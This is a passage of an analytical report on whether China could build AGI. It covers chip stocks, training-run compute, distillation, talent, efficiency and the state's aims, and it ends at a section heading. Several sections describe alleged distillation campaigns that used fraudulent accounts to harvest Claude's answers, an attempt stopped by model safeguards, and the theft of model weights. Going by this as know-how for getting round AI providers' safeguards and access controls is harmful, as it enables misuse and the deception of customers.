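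The effects will take some months to appear. Shipments in transit on November 19 have until December 21 to arrive, and cloud companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to chips in China and use foreign data centres to serve users. The White House may tighten the controls further, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

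### A Chinese total of about two million

Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad. Epoch AI found that 660,000 smuggled chips made up about a third of the total. It also found that the nearly 300,000 chips in known smuggling cases equalled a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million, and adding the 660,000 smuggled chips gives a similar total of just under 1.9 million.

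Epoch AI also puts the 660,000 at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which must therefore have been about 22 million. The results for its low, median and high smuggling estimates are:

| Smuggled | Chinese total | Smuggled share of Chinese total | China's share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

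Smuggling is the least certain part of the count, but even at the top of the estimated range, China had only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

China's share has probably fallen since then. Huawei's 880,000 and all 250,000 H200s would raise the Chinese total by about 60% in 2026, while Nvidia's output alone would double the world total. China would end the year with between 6% and 7% of the world total, not counting newly smuggled chips or the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers.

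### Checking the count from above

Satellite images let analysts check part of the total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

Epoch AI dated each building separately. It judged a building to be operating once the structure was complete and coloured smears in the images showed that its cooling-tower fans were turning. At one building it also noted cars parked outside. It excluded the northern part of the site, which lacked the cooling that AI chips need. From the cooling equipment, it estimated that the three working buildings used 170 megawatts of electrical power. It then divided this by the power that Huawei's chips use, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, to estimate computing capacity.

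The method can give a wrong count if the buildings contain different chips from the ones Epoch AI assumed, or if many racks are empty. A sixth building, due in 2028, will reportedly have room for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of its racks will be full, which is the reported rate for the area. With chips half as fast as an H100, the building would add about 38,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, over half as many as all of China had at the end of 2025. Another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents. Together the two sites hold about a tenth of the national total, so most Chinese chips must be elsewhere,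 some of them in sites that analysts have not found.

### The cost of one training run

Two million chips is far more than a single training run needs. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Large clusters waste much of that while chips wait for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 40%, or about 4×10^14 operations a second. For a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days:

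chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. Buying them at $25,000 each would cost about $800 million, but they would still be useful afterwards.

A run of this size can produce an excellent model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to an online forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

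Anthropic said only that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOPs, so some may have used more. One commenter in that thread guesses that Anthropic's strongest models exceeded 10^26, and that Fable 5 may have needed 3×10^26, which would take 96,000 H100s for 90 days. The same commenter expects about 1.5×10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January, which would take 480,000 H100s over the same period. A less skilled developer would also need more compute than Anthropic for the same result. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

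Many countries could still pay for one run of 10^26 operations, but a laboratory needs many more chips for experiments before the final run and to serve users afterwards. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend chips are only for serving users, and they would equal about 80,000 H100s, two and a half times as many as the run requires.

A country's chips also help any one laboratory less if dozens of companies share them. Suppose ten Chinese developers divided 1.9 million H100-equivalents equally. If each used half its share to serve users and half of the rest for experiments, each would have about 47,500 left for training. With those, a developer could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two months, but 3×10^26 would take six months and 1.5×10^27 would take two and a half years. A developer with a third of the country's chips, roughly as many as xAI had at the end of 2025, could finish the largest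 run in about nine months if it divided them in the same way.

Blablová and Rahman calculated that Huawei's planned chip output for 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for 100 training runs of 10^26 operations each. But companies would spread the chips across dozens of projects and use many of them to serve users, and large Huawei clusters had a record of low chip utilisation. An assessor therefore needs to know how many chips the best-supplied Chinese laboratory controls and how it allocates them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power, which would make such assessments much easier.

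### How well chip counts predict the leader

Some analysts think computing power will decide who leads in AI. CFR argues that the chip gap is growing while better models increase China's need for chips, so export controls should stay. The advantage of running more copies of a model could also grow as AI does a larger share of the research. The delays that Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly face without foreign chips support this view.

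Chip counts have made Chinese laboratories look much weaker than they were. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, 2026).

If the United States had 72% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had about 16 million, more than eight times as many as China. It would have passed China's end-of-2025 level about three years earlier if its stock had been doubling every year, or about two years earlier if it had been tripling. By this rough calculation, someone judging by chips alone would have expected Chinese models to be two or three years behind, whereas Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months.

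The difference must come from something other than chips in China. Chinese laboratories may use computing power more efficiently, copy more from American models or rent more chips abroad than the counts include. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said computing power is less closely linked to frontier capability than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

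Chip counts are better for ruling programmes out than for ranking them. A programme with access to only 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so it could not match a model trained on that scale on its own unless its methods were far more efficient. Among programmes with 50,000 chips or more, the count is a better guide to how many users they can serve and how many ideas they can test than to which has the best model.

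## Judging skill, copying and efficiency

If skill has kept Chinese laboratories closer to the frontier than expected from their chips, they would keep that advantage after losing all contact with American companies, but if they have relied on copying, they could lose that help. An analyst judging whether a follower could build AGI by itself therefore has to estimate how much of its present capability it could reproduce if the leader cut it off.

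### Three ways to make up for a lack of chips

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete with them. Such a company can invent better methods, reproduce methods that others have published or leaked, or train its models on the output of stronger ones. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the leaders. If a new technique halves the computing power everyone needs for training, a company with ten times the chips keeps its tenfold advantage.

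A follower can pass the leader only by inventing something new. A laboratory that reproduces a known method can expect the same results as its predecessor, and a model that imitates a stronger one has less to learn from it as the gap narrows. Copying can still help a follower overtake later, because it frees chips and staff for new research.

A shortage of chips can encourage invention, because it gives a company a strong reason to look for savings. The company also loses less than a giant would when a gamble fails, since its training runs are smaller. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and most of the computing at AI companies goes on experiments, so companies with more chips can test more. Some inventions also save more at a larger scale. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models. Google and OpenAI, which have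 plenty of chips, produced modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with computing power, and the first reasoning models. On this record, invention probably favours companies with more chips, though one discovery of that size by a follower would weaken that conclusion.

Reproducing a method is often quicker than inventing it. Researchers talk to one another and change jobs, and sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it needed about half the computing power. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after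 OpenAI showed its first o1 model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 operations to train, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

The leaders can copy too, and may do it faster. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement. A follower also has to do its own training, and if that takes three months, the leader has had three more months to advance. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently has not removed their need for research. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

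Distillation most clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger rival to copy. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

### What a model learns from a stronger one

Distillation originally meant training a smaller model (the "student") on the probabilities that a stronger one (the "teacher") gives to every possible next word. If asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%, and the student would learn both figures. Someone who uses a rival's model over the internet usually gets only the word "Canberra", so the student learns less from each example.

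DeepSeek tested how much smaller models can learn from R1 by distilling it into models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA. Sizes are in billions of active parameters, the parameters a model uses for each token.

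| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scored little above the 25% expected from guessing. A buyer who saw only the MATH scores would think that distillation loses almost no ability.

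The savings vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained, so distillation's contribution was probably less than sixfold. People who compared GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred the full model only 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models are often much worse at recalling facts.

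A follower can't get everything through distillation. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still needs chips and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The leader can also withhold its best models from the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use.

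### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and it gave figures for five.

Converting the exchanges to tokens makes them easier to compare with DeepSeek's experiment. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the rough figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

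| Company | Period | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 billion |
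| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 billion |

DeepSeek's total in February was less than half the data it had used to distil R1, too little to explain much of the company's success. Most of the other totals are far larger than R1's 4 billion tokens, but they are upper limits on the useful training data because the companies also used Claude for other work. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for example, cleaned up text it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If that is true, some customers judged Kimi by Claude's answers. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by running a model's published weights instead of using the developer's service.

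Anthropic has explained in general terms how it identified the companies. In February it matched internet addresses and account data, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. This evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check the records behind it.

Even if every figure is right, the exchanges show only that the companies collected Claude's answers, not how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had gathered, but it gives no measurements. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* looked for a jump in benchmark scores and found that leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about August to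 October 2025. Distillation could be the cause, but the analyst also suggests other explanations, including that following is easier than leading, that developers may train for well-known tests, and that the comparison picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

Some researchers look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI notes that one such comparison could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

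### The claim about Claude Fable 5

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration still supports open-weight models and ordinary distillation but objects to large-scale covert copying. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had copied Fable.

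Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside experts called the accusation political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Whether output is copyrighted matters in court, but it doesn't affect how much Moonshot could do on its own.

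Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts it 37 days before K3. US restrictions then took Fable offline for part of June, so July 1 is probably when it came back.

Fifteen days would be far too short to build a model of K3's size, so K3 cannot have been built on Fable. But a developer can add a rival's answers late in training. A dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used for the student models it trained on R1's answers would take about 400,000 exchanges. At the average rate Anthropic counted from May to July, Moonshot could have collected that many in under two days.

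Anthropic's own evidence gives the claim about Fable little support. Its September report describes the campaigns as targeting its Opus models, and almost all the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded went to Opus. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model. It also describes an attempt on Fable that Z.ai abandoned because of the model's safeguards. The public evidence is therefore fairly strong that Moonshot distilled Claude, but weak that it distilled Fable. K3's poor hacking scores, a possible sign of distillation, don't show which Claude model it learned from.

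### What happened when access tightened

The events of November 2026 come closest to a real test of how Chinese companies would manage alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and the United States had just restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both changes as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

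Moonshot responded by distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The company did not immediately respond to Reuters, which first reported the switch. Moonshot has also been trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The switch suggests that Moonshot values distillation highly. It also means that Moonshot has not yet had to work without distillation, and that American companies would have to act together to stop it.

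Z.ai's experience is more informative. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 while GLM-5.5 was delayed, partly by safeguards against distillation. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large, The Business Times reports. If so, Z.ai can still improve its models when distillation gets harder, at least by building on an existing one. Analysts can't use this case to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of chips, because the new computing rule may also delay GLM-5.5.

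### Original Chinese methods

DeepSeek has published methods that are clearly its own. One is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a language model needs as it writes. The model stores information about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it, and MLA compresses this store into a much smaller set of numbers. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93% less memory for this store than one of its earlier models. This saving is especially useful in a country short of advanced memory chips.

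Another is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. The usual earlier method needed a second large network to predict how well the model would do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

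DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it did not get the idea by studying that model. American developers have since adopted the method. The Allen Institute for AI used a variant to train Olmo 3, and Nvidia has used GRPO for some of its Nemotron models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so it is harder to tell what they have taken from Chinese papers.

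Epoch AI thinks MLA and GRPO show "great research taste". Some of the researchers who defended Moonshot in July also praised technical innovations in K3, according to Shen. Even Anthropic, the Chinese companies' chief accuser, credits them with "world-class" talent in *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter controls. But it argues that their inventions have not made up for their lack of chips.

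A company can use both original methods and distillation. If DeepSeek lost access to every American model, MLA would keep working, but any supply of Claude's answers would stop. An assessor should therefore list a company's methods separately and ask which depend on someone else's model.

### Talent

In April 2025, researchers at Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those had returned to China, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). China can evidently train a frontier team without sending most of its members abroad.

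The study can't show that Chinese researchers usually go home after studying in America, because it sampled only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Anyone who stayed in California to work for OpenAI would be left out. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Pay may be one reason. Junior research scientists earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

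The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, and more still arrive than leave. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the latest year. For every 100 who arrived in 2017, 11 arrived in the latest year and about 55 the year before. Because about half of the decline happened in a single year, it is too early to call it a steady trend, and its effect on the total number of researchers will take time to build up.

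The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits help keep staff and secrets in China, but they also reduce what Chinese researchers can learn from conversations abroad.

Head counts don't measure experience or access to chips, which both matter in a race to AGI. A few people who have managed very large training runs may contribute more than hundreds of recent graduates, and researchers with plenty of chips can test more ideas than equally talented people without them. Publication and citation counts are also incomplete. China received 20.6% of the world's AI citations in 2024 and the United States 12.6%, but American companies keep much of their best work secret.

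Laboratories now also use AI models for some of their development work. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to research new designs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Cutting off access would remove this help as well as the training data, so a laboratory with the same number of employees might get less done.

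### The arithmetic of efficiency

Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year. After a given number of months, a developer with up-to-date methods would therefore need this fraction of the original amount:

fraction needed = 6^(−months/12)

If the computing power needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, then after seven months it is 6^(−7/12), or about 35%, of the original amount. A follower that has learned the improved methods can therefore match the leader's results seven months late with about a third of the computing power, even if it has no special skill. By the same formula, a tenfold shortage of computing power equals 12 × ln(10)/ln(6), or about 15, months of progress.

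A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods should be about 15 months behind if the leader's training runs stay the same size. If it is only seven months behind, it must be getting about three and a half times as much out of its chips as the formula predicts.

Distillation could supply an advantage of that size, consistent with Epoch AI's guess that it narrows the gap several times, but so could better methods. The shortage may also be smaller than it looks, because a company with a tenth of the leader's total budget might put a larger share of it into one training run. Growth in the leader's runs doesn't explain the short gap by itself. If runs triple in size every year, a follower that always has a tenth as much computing power would be about 25 months behind. Even so, because several explanations are possible, a seven-month gap doesn't by itself prove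 either exceptional skill or large-scale copying.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cut-off. If the leader halts and the follower carries on alone with the chips it already has, the follower needs to improve its efficiency about 2.8 times to make up the seven months and reach the leader's level. If its extra advantage of three and a half times came entirely from distillation and disappeared with the cut-off, it would have to make up the full factor of ten.

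| Follower's own efficiency gains | Time to catch up if it keeps its advantage | Time to catch up if it loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 7 months | 15 months |
| Threefold a year | 11 months | 25 months |
| Twofold a year | 18 months | 40 months |

AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted, which is close to the 11 months in the table. In its essay, Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops both distillation and China's access to American chips. This largely overlaps the range of 15 to 25 months in the first two rows of the last column, though the quantities are not quite the same because Anthropic's prediction assumes that the United States keeps advancing.

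These figures depend most on the assumed rate at which the follower would improve on its own. Nobody has observed that rate, because no Chinese laboratory has worked without American models and papers to learn from. The sixfold rate is also an estimate. At threefold a year, a tenfold shortage would equal 25 months instead of 15. The formula assumes efficiency gains are equally useful at every scale, although some work best in very large runs. New chips would shorten the times in the table, while a shortage of chips for experiments could lengthen them. The last column is pessimistic, because a cut-off company would keep the models it had trained and the answers it had collected.

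### Theft as a shortcut

A state could avoid much of this work by stealing the leading model's weights, which would give it the leader's capability at once. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter, and a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer it in under seven hours. Laboratories can slow such a theft by limiting how much data leaves their systems.

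The state would still need chips to run the stolen model, and it could not fully work out from the weights how to build the next one. But it could distil the model far more thoroughly than a paying customer, because it would see all the model's reasoning and the probability of every possible next word, and no one could filter its questions or close its accounts. It could also use many copies of the model for its own AI research.

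Stolen methods might be worth more to a state that wants to keep up for years. At the sixfold rate, a secret technique that cut training costs by a factor of six would be worth a year of ordinary progress. An employee could carry it out in a short document or remember it, so limits on outgoing data would not stop the theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to two Chinese companies, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres, according to the US Justice Department.

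An analyst should keep the risk of theft separate from the estimate of a follower's own ability. Stealing the leader's model weights could close a seven-month gap overnight, but the follower would have no more chips or experienced researchers than before. If it learned nothing useful from the stolen model and the leader kept advancing, then seven months later the gap would again be seven months.

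## Judging whether China's government is aiming at AGI

China could have the chips and skill to build AGI and still use them mainly for other things. Whether it would depends partly on what its government wants, and analysts disagree about that. Some think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Others think it is pursuing AGI by routes that American laboratories neglect. A third view is that the companies' aims matter more than the government's, because the state could take over their work later.

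### Evidence of a government's aims

Official plans are the easiest evidence to find, but they guide action only loosely. China's five-year plans have changed from directives into guidelines, according to *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026). Researchers and local officials describe their own projects in the plans' language. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, found that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research as part of "AI Plus", the national programme for spreading AI through the economy. Officials can also use the "AGI" label for projects that may have other purposes. In April 2025 Shanghai officials published a list of "AGI innovation tasks", and the first was to build computing infrastructure for training robots, according to Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*. Such robots could serve AGI research or ordinary manufacturing,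 so the word "AGI" in a document is weak evidence of what the money is for.

Leaders' speeches can usually be interpreted in several ways. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Xi Jinping compared AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary animal of great speed and stamina, which should run both fast and steadily. Analysts can quote "fast" as evidence of a race or "steadily" as evidence of caution, depending on which they already expect. Business leaders can be clearer, but they don't speak for the government. According to Qian, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that China is focused on using AI to solve practical problems.

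Budgets should be better evidence, but nobody outside China knows how much it spends on AGI. William Hannas, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected Chinese funding plans for 2024 and 2025, which included money for large generative models and several brain-inspired approaches. But he told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knew the exact totals. Some of the large published figures don't measure spending. For example, the 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in Beijing city's plan for embodied AI is the value that officials want the local industry to reach. Procurement notices show that an agency bought servers, but rarely what it will run on them, and the most sensitive purchases may never be published.

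Controls on staff are also ambiguous evidence. Chinese authorities may have told researchers to avoid the United States because they were preparing a secret project or because they wanted to protect trade secrets. A laboratory that stops publishing may have joined a state project or may just be hiding its methods from competitors, as American companies do.

Beijing's control of chips is more revealing because it involves a trade-off. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions in July 2025, and it has pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware, as USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would let its laboratories buy every chip they could get. Beijing has accepted slower progress on models in exchange for a stronger chip industry, though a government that expected AGI only in the late 2030s might make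 the same choice.

### Translating "general AI"

The Chinese term behind much of this debate is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "for general use", so the phrase can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. CSET's English reports sometimes use "AGI" and sometimes "general artificial intelligence".

In its *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Chinese government promises to explore development paths for 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts it as the first since a brief mention at a 2023 Politburo study session. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be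 a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter traces the phrase back to 2017 but thinks it meant general-purpose AI then.

Qian accepts that reading for 2017 but not for 2026, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately. This argument is weaker than it looks in English. The plan uses the same adjective, 通用, for those models, so the wording alone doesn't prove that it means human-level AI. But general-purpose chatbots were widespread by 2026, and a government has no need to explore paths to something it already has, so the plan probably means something well beyond existing models. A guide to grading embodied AI, issued by China's National Library of Standards in October 2024, is clearer because AGI is its final stage.

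Other terms can mislead too. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI 安全 may be worried about runaway models or about foreign spies. English terms can cause the same confusion. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that it attached importance to President Trump's use of "super intelligence", but the ministry was responding to an American name for ordinary AI.

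### The case that Beijing wants AI in the economy

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, but want AI to make factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices more productive. In Chan's view, China is running several races at once, including races for efficient models, wide adoption and robots.

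The main policy text supports Chan. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government racing for AGI would be more likely to set targets for its best model or largest training cluster. The document does call for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, but gives no date or size for them.

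The Five-Year Plan has a similar balance. It mentions AI 30 times, but it mentions AGI only in part of one sentence and, as Qian points out, not in the executive summary. AI Safety in China describes the plan as a shift towards productive use of AI from the previous plan, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research.

China's ambition to lead in AI is harder to reconcile with Chan's argument. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set a goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. If the best systems in 2030 are AGI, China cannot lead without building one, so the government could end up pursuing AGI simply by keeping this goal.

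### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI by other routes

Hannas and colleagues think American analysts pay too much attention to language models. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes a state-driven Chinese effort that invests in such models but also pursues other routes to general AI, some inspired by the brain. The group's later work focuses on embodied AI, in which software learns by controlling a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body.

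Advocates of embodiment argue that language models learn only from descriptions of the world. A robot that drops a cup gets direct evidence of how cups behave, and it can share what it learns with every other robot on its network. Hannas and colleagues argue that China can therefore use robots to grow richer and approach AGI at the same time. If they are right, the economic goals of AI Plus are not evidence against an AGI programme.

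The CSET researchers list 17 official measures and events between May 2023 and October 2025. In the earliest, Beijing's city government named embodied and brain-like intelligence as new paths to explore. In the latest, the Communist Party's Central Committee included embodied AI among a handful of technologies for accelerated development. State-backed researchers often connect this work to AGI. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to it: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes Wuhan as an alternative springboard to AGI. The city has a "large social simulator" that is supposed to help achieve AGI while improving production. Caixin Global's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes another state-backed route, the Beijing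 Institute for General AI's design for systems that have their own motivations and values and would learn from small amounts of data.

These ideas have reached China's leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi.

All this shows that scientists with official support want AGI and that officials are paying for robots, but not that officials are paying for the robots in order to get AGI. China's workforce is shrinking, which is reason enough to want robots, and Qian thinks this is probably the state's motive. Many of the 17 measures would look the same if officials weren't pursuing AGI.

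The technical argument has also weakened, because language models now reason much better than they did when CSET described their limits. If these models lead to AGI, China's robots may have little effect on who reaches it first, but if progress on the models stalls, China's wider range of research could become an important advantage.

### The case that the companies matter more

Whatever the government's plans mean, leading Chinese founders say they want AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has described three bets on reaching it: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot to build models that lead to AGI, and one milestone Yang set was a system that keeps improving itself without human input. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a loop in which a model acts in the world and learns from the results. According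 to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards artificial superintelligence. His statement is an exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Founders have commercial reasons to talk like this. Zhang gave the interview shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public, and Alibaba sells cloud computing to AI developers. Laboratories' actions are better evidence. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. The institute also feeds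 records of the system's work back into training. Many American researchers expect to reach AGI through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. Qian thinks both organisations are attempting it, though neither used the term.

The state could leave this work to the companies and take over near the end. It has mobilised quickly before. Chan describes how two rounds of American restrictions turned China's long-standing chip policy into a "Manhattan Project-like program" for self-sufficiency. Trivium China points out that AI agents had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the Five-Year Plan. But results can lag behind policy, and China's chips are still well behind Nvidia's. A late takeover of AI research could also drive away the people who were making it work.

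### How far the state directs private laboratories

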